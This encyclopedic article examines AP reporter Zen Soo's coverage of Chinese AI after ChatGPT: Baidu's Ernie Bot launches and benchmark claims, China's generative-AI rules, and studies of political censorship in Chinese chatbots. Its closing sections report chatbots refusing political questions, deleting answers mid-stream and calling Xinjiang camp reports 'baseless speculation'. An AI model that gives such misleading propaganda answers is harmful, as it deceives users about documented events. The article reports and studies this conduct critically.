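# Zen Soo's reporting on Chinese chatbots and large language models after ChatGPT

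## Zen Soo's reports and the Chinese response to ChatGPT

Zen Soo is a journalist who covered technology, business and politics from Hong Kong for the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. At least five of Soo's AP reports cover Chinese AI companies in the two years after the San Francisco company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The earliest of these five is from March 2023, when the Chinese search company Baidu presented a rival, Ernie Bot, and the latest is from January 2025, when a new model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek shook stock markets. In these short news stories, Soo reported what companies announced, what the government required and how investors reacted, usually within hours of the event and long before anyone could know which claims would prove correct.

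### From the technology desk to a general beat

Soo came to the AP from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that the e-commerce group Alibaba has owned since 2016. According to the Milken Institute's biography, *Zen Soo*, Soo joined the paper in 2015, became a senior technology reporter, and wrote about Alibaba, the telecoms maker Huawei and Southeast Asian startups. The newspaper's own profile, also titled *Zen Soo*, adds e-commerce and mobile payments to the list. Soo also presented the paper's podcast *Inside China Tech* with the editor Chua Kong Ho. Soo had therefore already covered some of the companies that later competed to build chatbots.

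The profile gives Soo's time at the paper as 2015 to 2019, but the end date looks wrong. The South China Morning Post feed lists Soo's story on Alibaba's quarterly results on 13 February 2020, and a last piece, on a Huawei cybersecurity centre in Brussels, on 12 April 2020. On 18 April, Soo's name was on an AP story about the arrest of at least 14 democracy activists and a media tycoon in Hong Kong, which is the oldest entry on one page of PBS News' *Zen Soo, Associated Press*. Soo must have moved to AP at about that time.

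At the AP, technology became one of many subjects Soo covered. Two days before the first Ernie Bot report, PBS News ran a story by Soo on China reopening to tourists. Eight days after Baidu opened the chatbot to everyone, Soo wrote about a rainstorm that had closed Hong Kong's schools and stock exchange. The PBS News list of Soo's stories also includes typhoons, export figures and the sentencing of 45 Hong Kong activists, as well as earlier reports on pandemic controls, internet censorship and the protests at China's biggest iPhone factory. Business subjects appear more often in other outlets. Fortune's author page for Soo lists stories on TikTok, the Chinese-built C919 airliner and a new *Frozen* attraction at Hong Kong Disneyland, and Insurance Journal picked up stories on the payments company Ant Group and on Chinese hacking of Taiwanese organisations.

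It is unclear whether Soo still writes for the AP. As of June 2026, the newest entry on the PBS News list of Soo's stories is from 5 February 2025. As of November 2026, the newest at Fortune is from 14 February 2025. Fortune kept running AP stories from Hong Kong after that, since its page for Soo's AP colleague Kanis Leung has entries up to October 2026.

The Fortune and PBS lists of Soo's stories stop within ten days of each other, which suggests that Soo left the AP or changed jobs there early in 2025. Both lists are incomplete. Fortune's has nothing between September 2020 and November 2022, when Soo was plainly working, and neither includes any of the five AI reports. The PBS gap is better evidence because that list never went as long as five months without a story by Soo from 2022 until February 2025, and then went sixteen. Soo's reporting for the AP has probably ended, though this inference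 is based on bylines rather than an announcement.

### Chatbots and the models beneath them

A large language model is a program that answers questions and writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word. It learns to do this by training on very large amounts of text. Each wrong prediction during training leads to a small adjustment in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After enough training, the model can continue a typed question with plausible text that reads as an answer. Developers then train it further on people's judgements of good and bad answers. None of this training guarantees that the answers are true, so the model can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones.

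A chatbot is the product people use to converse with a large language model, including the app, the text box, the accounts and the filters on what users may ask. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and GPT-4 is one of the models OpenAI has used to run it. Baidu's chatbot is called Ernie Bot, and its model is called Ernie, short for "Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration", as Reuters' *China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023) explained. Generative AI is the broader term for AI that produces new text, images, sound or video.

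News copy, including Soo's, tends to blur the chatbot and the model. In August 2023, Soo described Ernie Bot as a "ChatGPT-equivalent language model" in *China's Baidu makes AI chatbot Ernie Bot publicly available*. In January 2025, *DeepSeek has rattled the AI industry* (Soo, 2025) referred to "Ernie Bot 4.0", which combines the chatbot's name with the model's version number. Newsday (2025) printed what seems to be a later version of that story, which correctly describes Ernie Bot as running on the Ernie 4.0 model. The distinction matters because user figures describe the chatbot, while a claim to match GPT-4 describes the model, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other.

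### China without ChatGPT

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT accounts in mainland China or Hong Kong. GZERO Media's *China wants ChatCCP, not ChatGPT* described entrepreneurs and investors racing to develop domestic alternatives while the Communist Party drafted rules for what chatbots could produce. Interest in ChatGPT was still intense. *ChatGPT in China*, from What's on Weibo, a site that follows Chinese social media, found many users asking why a Chinese company had not developed such a chatbot first. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, later wrote that ChatGPT "took many in China by surprise".

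Chinese companies were quick to announce their own chatbots. In early February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT appeared, Baidu said that its chatbot was nearly ready, and Alibaba said the same week that it was testing one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China* called the response a scramble, and Reuters called it a "frenzied rush" among both giants and startups. By the first anniversary of ChatGPT, China had more than 100 large language models, according to Che (2023) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*, although developers were short of the advanced chips needed to train them.

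Baidu announced Ernie Bot in early February, presented it in mid-March, and opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after new government rules had come into force. For nearly seven months, most readers had to rely on the company's own claims about what its chatbot could do.

Because ChatGPT was absent from China, Chinese companies competed with each other, rather than with OpenAI, for users at home. Yet they repeatedly compared their products with OpenAI's in public, and most people in China had no easy way to make the comparison themselves. Claiming to equal ChatGPT was therefore good publicity and hard for the home audience to check.

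### The reports

Five AP stories about Chinese AI companies carry Soo's byline:

- 16 March 2023, *Baidu unveils ChatGPT rival Ernie Bot*: Baidu presents its chatbot in Beijing.
- 31 August 2023, *China's Baidu makes AI chatbot Ernie Bot publicly available*: the chatbot opens to the general public.
- 17 October 2023, *Chinese search engine company Baidu unveils Ernie 4.0 AI model*: Baidu presents a new model and compares it with GPT-4.
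- 28 November 2023, *Chinese AI firm SenseTime denies research firm Grizzly's claim*: a company best known for facial recognition rejects an allegation that it inflated its revenue.
- 28 January 2025, *DeepSeek has rattled the AI industry*: a survey of the other leading Chinese models.

This list of five stories may well be incomplete, because AP stories are scattered over hundreds of outlets and no single public list has all of Soo's. Three of the five concern Baidu. The SenseTime story is about a dispute over the company's accounts rather than what a model can do, but it bears on how far investors could trust an AI company's own figures. The last story opens with DeepSeek but is mostly about its Chinese competitors: Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie Bot, Doubao from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and Kimi from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI.

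Soo's fifth report came fourteen months after the fourth. In that time the subject changed from whether Chinese companies could produce their own ChatGPT to whether China might have overtaken the United States, a worry Soo described in January 2025.

### How a wire report is made and reprinted

All five are wire reports, short news stories that an agency supplies to many outlets, which may cut them or change their headlines. The name comes from the telegraph. Editors at the agency check a reporter's text and send it out, and any subscribing newspaper, broadcaster or website can publish it. The most important facts go at the top so that an editor short of space can cut from the bottom. The agency sends out fuller or corrected versions during the day, but an outlet that has published an early version may never replace it.

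A single report by Soo exists in several forms, which sometimes differ greatly. The British news site The Independent ran her report on the opening of Ernie Bot in August 2023 as a full story, with a passage on the new Chinese rules. The website of ABC 17 News, an American television station, ran a single paragraph that mentioned the rules only by saying Beijing had taken steps to regulate the industry. But only the short version includes the fact that Ernie Bot was at the top of the chart of free apps in China by the afternoon. The station therefore cannot have made its paragraph just by trimming the text that The Independent used, and the AP must have circulated at least one other version.

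Some reprints also omit Soo's byline. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reprinted the March 2023 story with "(AP)" at the end and no reporter's name, and Newsday did something similar with the January 2025 survey. A search for Soo's name would miss both copies.

Figures also change between versions of a story, which can affect what readers believe. In the clearest case, the SenseTime story at Newsday says the company's shares "tumbled nearly 10%" after the allegation. The Macau Daily Times went to press later, and its version of the report by Soo says the shares fell as much as 9.7% early in the day, then recovered to close 4.9% down. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the first would think the shares had lost about twice as much as they had by the close. In the DeepSeek survey, the version by Soo in the Lincoln Daily News gives Ernie Bot more than 300 million users as of June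 2024, while the Newsday version gives 340 million as of November 2024. The AP had probably found a newer figure, though without the dates the difference could look like an error.

Agencies also reuse their own background material. In August 2023 Soo reported the view of Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, that a public release would let the company collect "massive real-world human feedback" and so improve its models. Soo repeated the phrase in the survey seventeen months later, attributing it to Baidu. This is ordinary practice and saves time, but the second appearance doesn't confirm the first, because both come from the same statement by Li.

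The dateline, the place name at the head of a wire report, shows where the reporter was working. The Associated Press story on Ernie 4.0 has a Hong Kong dateline, but Robin Li demonstrated the model at Baidu's annual conference in Beijing, some 2,000 kilometres to the north. Soo was very likely following the event from a distance and could describe only what Baidu chose to show.

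## Baidu's demonstrations, its claims and the share price

Baidu presented Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023 with a recorded video in which the chatbot answered questions about *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese science-fiction novel, and made an image from a written prompt. Many people had expected a live demonstration, according to Soo's story as printed in The Standard (AP, 2023). Robin Li admitted that the bot was not yet perfect and said Baidu was going ahead because demand was high. Baidu's shares fell 10% after the video and closed 6.4% down.

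Li also said that 650 companies had signed up to use Ernie Bot, and Baidu put its research and development spending for 2022 at 23.3 billion yuan, about a fifth of its revenue. Neither number is evidence that the chatbot worked. Signing up takes little commitment, and the AP did not report how many of the 650 had used the bot or were paying for it. The research budget covered the whole company, including self-driving cars, with no separate figure for Ernie.

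### What a recording can show

A chatbot can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so someone making a recording can ask repeatedly and keep the best attempt. If a chatbot answers a question well one time in five, the chance of getting at least one good answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Nothing suggests that Baidu did this, but viewers could not rule it out, so the video showed at most that Ernie Bot had produced those answers once.

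Investors noticed the problem immediately. *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the fund manager Yu Yingbo, who complained that the demonstrations did not look spontaneous and that "so far it's all just PowerPoints". The recorded examples also included a company name and slogan, a 600-word business newsletter and a poem based on a Chinese idiom. A mediocre language model can look good at these tasks because they have no single right answer to check against.

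In The Star's *Chip war and censorship hobble Chinese tech giants in chatbot race*, the French news agency AFP gave another account of the weak showing. It reported that Baidu had kept to simple recorded questions to avoid politically or factually incorrect answers, and it blamed censorship and American limits on chip sales for China's lag. The chip explanation is hard to believe for March 2023, because AFP also reported that Chinese companies had stockpiled chips before the limits took effect and that the damage would take time. Haste is a better explanation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told AFP that OpenAI had probably spent as long testing GPT-4 as Baidu had spent building Ernie Bot. Li came close to agreeing during the presentation, asking why Baidu needed to launch an imperfect product that day and answering, "Because the market demands it."

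### The chatbot "developed in 2019"

According to the AP, Li said the first version of Ernie Bot dated from 2019. Baidu published something called Ernie that year, but it was not a chatbot.

*ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a language model that Baidu's researchers trained to guess hidden parts of Chinese text. They began by hiding 15% of the characters at random, then hid whole phrases, and finally whole names. The last two steps were the new idea. In a sentence about Harry Potter, a model can guess a missing "Potter" from "Harry" alone, but if the entire name is missing, it has to use the rest of the sentence, for instance the fact that J. K. Rowling wrote the books.

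The model had roughly 100 million parameters, the same size as the basic version of BERT, a Google model from 2018. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion. Sun and colleagues tested their model on five Chinese-language tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, picking out people's names, and choosing the right answer to a question from a list. It beat BERT on all five, usually by about one percentage point. When filling in a blank for the capital of Australia, it wrongly answered Melbourne.

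The model came closest to conversation in training, when it read some text from Baidu's discussion forum Tieba and had to judge whether an exchange was real or whether the researchers had swapped in a random reply. This task is useful for learning how questions and answers fit together, but none of the five tests required the model to write a reply. The Ernie family of models can therefore fairly be dated to 2019, but that date is misleading for Ernie Bot. It is unclear whether the confusion began with Li or with the AP's paraphrase.

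The AP copy also gets Ernie's full name slightly wrong, with "of" where Sun and colleagues wrote "through".

### What the share price measured

The 6.4% fall wiped about $3 billion off Baidu's value, according to Taylor. But the share price was not a reliable measure of what investors thought of Ernie Bot. In February, the shares had jumped almost 15% on the news that a chatbot was coming, before any investor had seen it. They rallied the day after the launch because brokerages had published positive reviews. The Star reported that analysts at one of these brokerages, the American bank Citigroup, were among the few people Baidu had invited to try the bot.

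Ernie Bot was presumably the same program on 16 March and 17 March, but investors knew more about it on the second day. Share prices move when news differs from what investors expected, so even a good product can push the price down if they had hoped for a brilliant one. The fall on 16 March is decent evidence that investors had expected more than a video. The rally is slightly better evidence about the bot itself, since the analysts who prompted it had at least used the bot, although Baidu chose who got access.

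Charlie Chai of the research firm 86Research called the launch a disappointment for many but still advised clients to hold the shares, because he thought Baidu was the best bet in Chinese AI.

### October 2023: a live demonstration and a bigger claim

Baidu corrected the most obvious mistake seven months later, at its annual conference on 17 October, when Li typed or spoke requests to Ernie 4.0 in front of the audience. Soo reported that Li had it make advertising posters and a marketing video, and come up with a martial arts novel with characters of different personalities. Bloomberg's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) also mentions questions about buying property and some mathematics problems. Li then told the audience that Ernie 4.0 was "not inferior in any aspect to GPT-4".

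A live demonstration is better evidence than a recording because the company can't discard bad attempts, but the company still chooses the questions and can rehearse them. More importantly, GPT-4 was not part of the demonstration, so watching Baidu's model write a novel could not show whether the two models were equal.

Li's earlier comparisons of Ernie Bot with ChatGPT gave some reason to be suspicious of the October claim. In March, Li called Ernie Bot "close to ChatGPT or even ChatGPT-4", according to Taylor. Later that month, Li told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that it was "two months behind" ChatGPT, then explained that closing such a gap could take anything from a short time to "forever". The South China Morning Post reported both remarks.

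Soo handled the claim carefully, attributing the comparison to Li, using the word "claiming" in the first sentence, and telling readers that only invited people could use Ernie 4.0. ABC17 News' *Baidu says its AI is in the same league as GPT-4* noted that Baidu gave no date for a wider release. But the report included no one from outside Baidu, and Li is the only person the AP quoted in either the March or the October text.

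The Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard included an outside opinion in its story, *China's Baidu unveils new Ernie AI version to rival GPT-4*. Lu Yanxia of the consultancy IDC found no major highlights compared with the previous version, but expected significant improvements to show once people could use the model. Lu was commenting on the same demonstration that Soo described, so the opinion adds little to what anyone knew about Ernie 4.0. But readers did learn that an informed person had watched Li's performance and come away unconvinced, which they could not have learned from the AP story.

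### Down 1.7%, or 1.5%, or 1.32%

Soo reported that Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 1.7% after the announcement. Bloomberg reported a fall of about 1.5%, and The Business Standard reported 1.32% in morning trading. The figures probably differ because they were taken at different times. The Independent's copy of Soo's story is timestamped 06:52 in London (13:52 in Hong Kong), about two hours before the market closed, while Bloomberg's story appeared after the close. Unless The Independent updated its copy without changing the timestamp, Soo's figure was from the middle of the day.

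The Business Standard reported that the Hang Seng Index, the main measure of the Hong Kong market, was up 0.7% that morning. Baidu's shares were down 1.32%, so they did 2.02 percentage points worse than the market. The reaction therefore looks somewhat worse than it does from Soo's figure alone.

However, a two-point move in a day is ordinary for a single technology company, and Bloomberg reported the same day that Washington was tightening its limits on AI chip sales to China. Investors may have been disappointed by Ernie 4.0, worried about chips, or reacting to neither. The much larger fall in March is far easier to connect to Baidu's presentation because it began while the presentation was under way.

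### How Ernie did in other people's tests

Within months, several groups had tested Baidu's claim to match GPT-4. Some had already examined earlier versions. Soon after the March launch, Coco Feng of the South China Morning Post found that Ernie Bot was better than ChatGPT on recent events but that it avoided certain political questions. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China’s answer to ChatGPT?* gave Ernie 65 out of 100 and GPT-4 90, and found Ernie's answers clunky and its help with code rudimentary.

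In June 2023, Baidu announced that a newer model, Ernie 3.5, had beaten GPT-3.5 overall and GPT-4 in Chinese. The evidence was a test by the state-run newspaper China Science Daily, according to the South China Morning Post. *Ernie vs ChatGPT*, a hands-on comparison from that year, reported that Baidu also acknowledged Ernie 3.5 was "slightly inferior" to GPT-4 overall. A test by the Xinhua Institute, a think tank belonging to China's state news agency, ranked Ernie first among the Chinese chatbots but behind both OpenAI models.

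Ernie 3.5 scored 6.14 out of 10 on *AlignBench* (2023), a Chinese-language test graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.08 for GPT-3.5 and 7.53 for GPT-4. Ernie beat GPT-4 at advanced Chinese understanding, 7.60 to 6.93, but did much worse in mathematics, 5.03 to 7.56. Baidu's June claim was therefore defensible for understanding Chinese but wrong for difficult tasks done in Chinese.

Ernie 4.0 was clearly stronger. *E-EVAL* (Hou, Ao and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,351 multiple-choice questions from Chinese homework and local school exams. Ernie 4.0 answered 85.5% correctly and GPT-4 70.6%. GPT-4's results contain an error, because its listed scores of 81.9% on primary school questions, 76.8% on middle school and 70.6% on high school can't average 70.6%. Based on those separate scores, its average should be about 75%, which still leaves Ernie ten points ahead. Both were behind Alibaba's Qwen,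 at 88.9%. The top three models, including Ernie 4.0, also got a primary school question wrong, answering that a runner who took 92 seconds was faster than one who took 75.

The broadest comparison came from the University of Hong Kong. *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (蒋, 李 and 苗, 2024) evaluated 14 models in Chinese, using human grading of open-ended answers, exam questions and safety tests. The models included GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the upgrade that OpenAI announced in November 2023, a few weeks after Li's speech.

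| Score out of 100 | Ernie 4.0 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language ability | 80.03 | 80.60 | 82.59 |
| School and university subjects | 73.07 | 65.79 | 67.82 |
| Safety and responsibility | 68.25 | 59.00 | 67.25 |
| Weighted total | 74.58 | 69.95 | 73.66 |

Ernie came first, 4.6 points above GPT-4. More than half of that lead, about 2.5 points, came from the safety section, where models scored points for refusing dangerous requests and giving responsible advice. Most people who heard Li's claim would have been thinking of the other two sections, exam subjects and general language. Ernie was well ahead on exam subjects and level with GPT-4 on general language. It was weaker than GPT-4 at some tasks, including acting out a given situation, where it scored 70 to GPT-4's 78. The researchers limited their result to Chinese and warned that the small gaps between leading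 models might not be statistically significant.

By April 2024, Baidu's position had worsened. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 Turbo led Ernie 4.0 by more than four points on SuperCLUE, a Chinese test of 32 models on 2,194 questions.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of judges. SuperCLUE used four AI models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and a model may score answers like its own more highly. The Hong Kong researchers suspected this bias when a version of GPT-3.5 they tried as a judge ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. SuperCLUE's team checked its judges by hand on 100 questions and found 93.8% reliability, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The type of question probably matters more. Ernie's best results were on Chinese exams, where GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it was trained on relatively little Chinese text.

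In December 2023, CNN journalists Toh and Gan compared the two chatbots, each in its main language, in *We asked GPT-4 and Chinese rival ERNIE the same questions*. Ernie had information about recent news that GPT-4 lacked, and both wrote sensible emails asking for a pay rise. Ernie wrote nine lines when asked for a haiku, which has three. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CNN that Ernie still trailed GPT-4 on an industry benchmark, but by less than before.

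Li's claim that Ernie 4.0 was "not inferior in any aspect" to GPT-4 was too strong, because Ernie was worse in several respects, most obviously in English. A more modest claim, that Ernie 4.0 was about as good as GPT-4 for someone asking questions in Chinese, holds up surprisingly well, but it became outdated almost immediately, when OpenAI released a better model.

### Ernie after 2023

Ernie Bot matched GPT-4 in Chinese, but by March 2025 chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI had overtaken it in popularity, according to Fortune. Baidu had opened Ernie 4.0 to paying subscribers in November 2023, and Ernie's reported user total rose from 45 million in October 2023 to 430 million in November 2024. Lim (2025), in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*, attributed the later figure to Baidu. Newsday's copy of the AP's DeepSeek survey has 340 million for the same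 month, so somebody probably swapped two digits. Either total could include many people who had stopped using the chatbot, if it counts everyone who ever signed up.

Baidu responded by announcing in February 2025 that Ernie Bot would be free from 1 April, and its shares closed 5.5% higher. It made every tier free in mid-March instead, when it released the models Ernie 4.5 and X1. It also promised to make its models open-source from 30 June, and said that Ernie 4.5 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at generating text, this time citing several benchmarks.

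Ernie's standing in 2026 is harder to establish because the recent figures describe Baidu's business more than its language model. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) reports that an Ernie image model scored 0.554 on a Chinese image-generation test, against 0.474 for an OpenAI model from 2025. On another test, the Ernie model came slightly behind ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. These image results are little evidence of how well Ernie writes or reasons.

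In the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's revenue from its main AI businesses rose 37% to 13.2 billion yuan, according to *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 中国商报. More than 60% of that came from cloud infrastructure, which includes renting out computing power. Revenue from AI applications was flat, and Baidu's main app had 604 million monthly users in September, down from 708 million a year earlier. *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026), from the financial news service Yicai (第一财经), reported that revenue from outside customers using models through Baidu's Qianfan platform had grown more than twelvefold. That could be good news for Ernie, but Qianfan has also offered other companies' models, including a Chinese version of Meta's Llama 2 that the Hong Kong researchers tested, so it is unclear how much of the large increase in Baidu's AI sales since 2023 comes from Ernie.

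## Government permission to release chatbots to the public

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after China's rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect. By that afternoon the app topped Apple's chart of free apps in China, and Baidu's shares rose more than 3%, Soo reported. Two competitors, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, released their models the same day.

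The AP inferred from the release that Beijing had approved Ernie Bot. This was a good inference, because three rival companies were unlikely to have picked the same Thursday by chance. They had probably all been waiting for approval from the same regulator.

Robin Li called the new rules "more pro-innovation than regulation". Li's company needed the regulator's goodwill, so this praise is weak evidence of what the rules were like.

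### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies in July 2023. AGORA's archive of AI laws includes an English translation (2023).

The rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank can therefore use a language model to summarise its internal files without following these rules, but it must comply if it offers the model to customers in an app.

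Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve virtues, including patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or "fake and harmful". Some of these bans would be familiar in many countries, but the ban on harming the nation's image is much broader, and a truthful answer about a massacre or a famine could violate it.

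Article 9 makes the provider responsible for a chatbot's output as the producer of that content, so it cannot argue, as a search engine can, that somebody else wrote the material. If the provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating that content, remove it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Since nobody can predict everything a language model will write, the safest course for a company is to make the model refuse whole subjects.

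Other articles require companies to train their models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Companies must not unlawfully keep users' questions in a form that identifies who asked them. This limits the user feedback that Li hoped would improve the model, though a ban on only unlawful retention could still let companies keep many of these records.

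Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The filing includes details of the service, the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of it. The Measures do not define which services have these properties, but a chatbot that millions of people can ask about politics is an obvious candidate.

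For most violations, Article 21 relies on penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Under Article 20, the CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

### How the April draft was softened

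The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, compared it with the final text on the day of publication. The final version added an exemption for services that are not open to the public and dropped a duty to make users register under their real names.

The most important change for Baidu concerned the security assessment and the filing. The draft required every company to complete both before offering a service to the public. The final text requires them only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it no longer says they must be completed before the service is offered.

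The CAC issued the draft alone, but the final version also carries the names of the science and industry ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. These bodies have more interest than an internet censor in seeing the AI industry grow. Some changes still made the rules stricter for companies, as the final text has a longer list of the kinds of discrimination they must prevent, including by age, occupation and health.

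Li's description was therefore fair as a comparison with the draft, but it was too generous to the final rules. The revised rules kept the duties on political content, which affect what a chatbot can tell its users more than any other part does.

### From filing to permission

Practice has been stricter than the final text, which, read literally, seems to let a company launch a chatbot and complete the paperwork later. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise asked whether the filing system was mere registration or effectively a licence, and found that two leading scholars disagreed. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observation that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment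 came to essentially the opposite conclusion.

This question depends on whether officials can stop a launch, and the evidence favours Sheehan. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, a company first has to address 31 risks set out in a technical standard. It filters its training data, monitors what users type and what the model writes, and then tests the model itself or hires a testing firm. The standard is not legally binding, and passing these tests is not enough for a public release, because the authorities also run their own tests first.

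Politics is a large part of those checks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment finding that CAC teams' audits focused strongly on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. The paper also describes Article 17 as requiring the assessment and filing before release. Article 17 does not contain that wording, but the description is a better guide to what companies have to do in practice. The AP was right to treat the opening of Ernie Bot as a sign of approval, even though the legal term is only "filing".

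### Soo's summary of the rules

The longer version of Soo's story, which The Independent printed, says that China issued the rules on 15 August, but that was the day they took effect. The rules are dated 10 July, and the CAC published them on 13 July, so Baidu had the final text for seven weeks, not two, before opening Ernie Bot. It had known the general direction since April.

The German broadcaster DW makes the same mistake in *China*, its report on the release, which describes the rules as "issued this month". DW credits the AP and AFP for its story, so it may have taken the date from one of them and can't count as independent support.

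The rules include both the security reviews and the government access to companies' technology and data that Soo mentioned, although the access is narrower than Soo's description suggests. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with official inspections by explaining their training data and algorithms and providing the necessary technical help. It also requires inspectors to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

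Soo's more serious omission was the duty to uphold core socialist values. DW included it, along with the ban on threatening national security, and named the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown as a subject on which Beijing tightly controls information. Soo's readers would have learned that China checked chatbots for security, but not that "security" included their political answers. This was probably the most useful fact in the rules for someone wondering how Ernie Bot would differ from ChatGPT.

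### Whether the United States had similar rules

Soo also wrote that the United States had no such regulations. This was correct in August 2023. American chatbot companies had to follow general laws, such as those on copyright and consumer protection, but there was no national law specifically for generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Washington had still "largely declined to act".

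Some US states have since passed AI safety laws. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls California the first state to directly regulate developers of the most powerful models. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models with revenue of at least $500 million must write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Illinois followed with an AI safety law in July 2026, according to a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

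Soo's sentence would therefore need a qualification today. But SB 53 is a different kind of law from the Interim Measures. California does not test a chatbot's political answers or require a developer to get the state's permission to release one.

American companies also restrict their chatbots, and some users outside China argue that this is no different from Chinese censorship. In ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago calls the comparison a false equivalence. Wang argues that American restrictions are typically for safety and at least in principle open to public debate, while the Chinese state imposes its own and allows no appeal. The point about state control is stronger than the one about safety, because companies everywhere can have mixed motives, but an American developer can usually remove a refusal it dislikes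 without asking a regulator.

### How the chatbots answer political questions

In the months after its launch, when users asked about Tiananmen or human rights in Xinjiang, Ernie refused to answer, suggested another topic, or restarted the chat, according to ChinaFile. One Chinese developer suspected that the authorities might suspend Ernie soon after its public release because it was hard to filter thoroughly. But Ernie Bot was still on the CAC's list in spring 2025, as was DeepSeek, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

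The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders later tested Ernie, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Its researchers set up accounts located in New York and gave each chatbot the same set of more than 100 prompts in simplified Chinese, covering about 30 topics. None of the three gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. When the researchers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it began to write one, but the whole answer vanished as soon as Liu's name started to appear.

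The three chatbots differed mainly in how they responded. DeepSeek refused to answer most often, and did so plainly. Qwen and Ernie wrote longer answers that could be more misleading. When asked about the camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Qwen called the reports "baseless speculation" and described the camps as vocational training centres, while Ernie attributed the reports to hostile forces. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results.

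The examples are striking, but Reporters Without Borders gave no refusal rates and did not ask a Western chatbot the same questions. One question was about the group's own press freedom ranking, so it was not a neutral judge of the answers.

Pan and Xu's study is more careful, though it leaves out Qwen. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and Ernie Bot 32%, compared with between 0% and 2.8% for the American models.

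Pan and Xu's study also covers all three companies that released models on 31 August 2023. Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, while Zhipu's ChatGLM, tested in a version from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused only 10%. The difference suggests an effect of the rules, but the comparison involves only a few models from different companies, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it, as Pan and Xu acknowledge.

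Deliberate restriction is the most natural explanation for the Chinese models' refusals, although the study can't prove that the regulations caused them. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models don't refuse simply because they are worse. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese training text mattered, but the language made less difference than the model's country of origin. The study's figure for Ernie comes from a 2023 version.

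Refusal rates depend on how researchers define a refusal. ChinaFile reports that a University of Southern California team asked DeepSeek's R1 model more than 600 sensitive questions and got no answer at all to under 2% of them. Pan and Xu also counted polite replies that the model could not answer, which probably explains part of the difference in rates. The California team was more worried about answers that avoided the question or repeated propaganda, because a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

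DeepSeek's vanishing answer suggests that some of the censorship happens outside the model, in a filter that checks the text as it appears. People who download DeepSeek and run it on their own computers avoid much of the censorship, according to ChinaFile, but some of it comes from training and is harder to remove.

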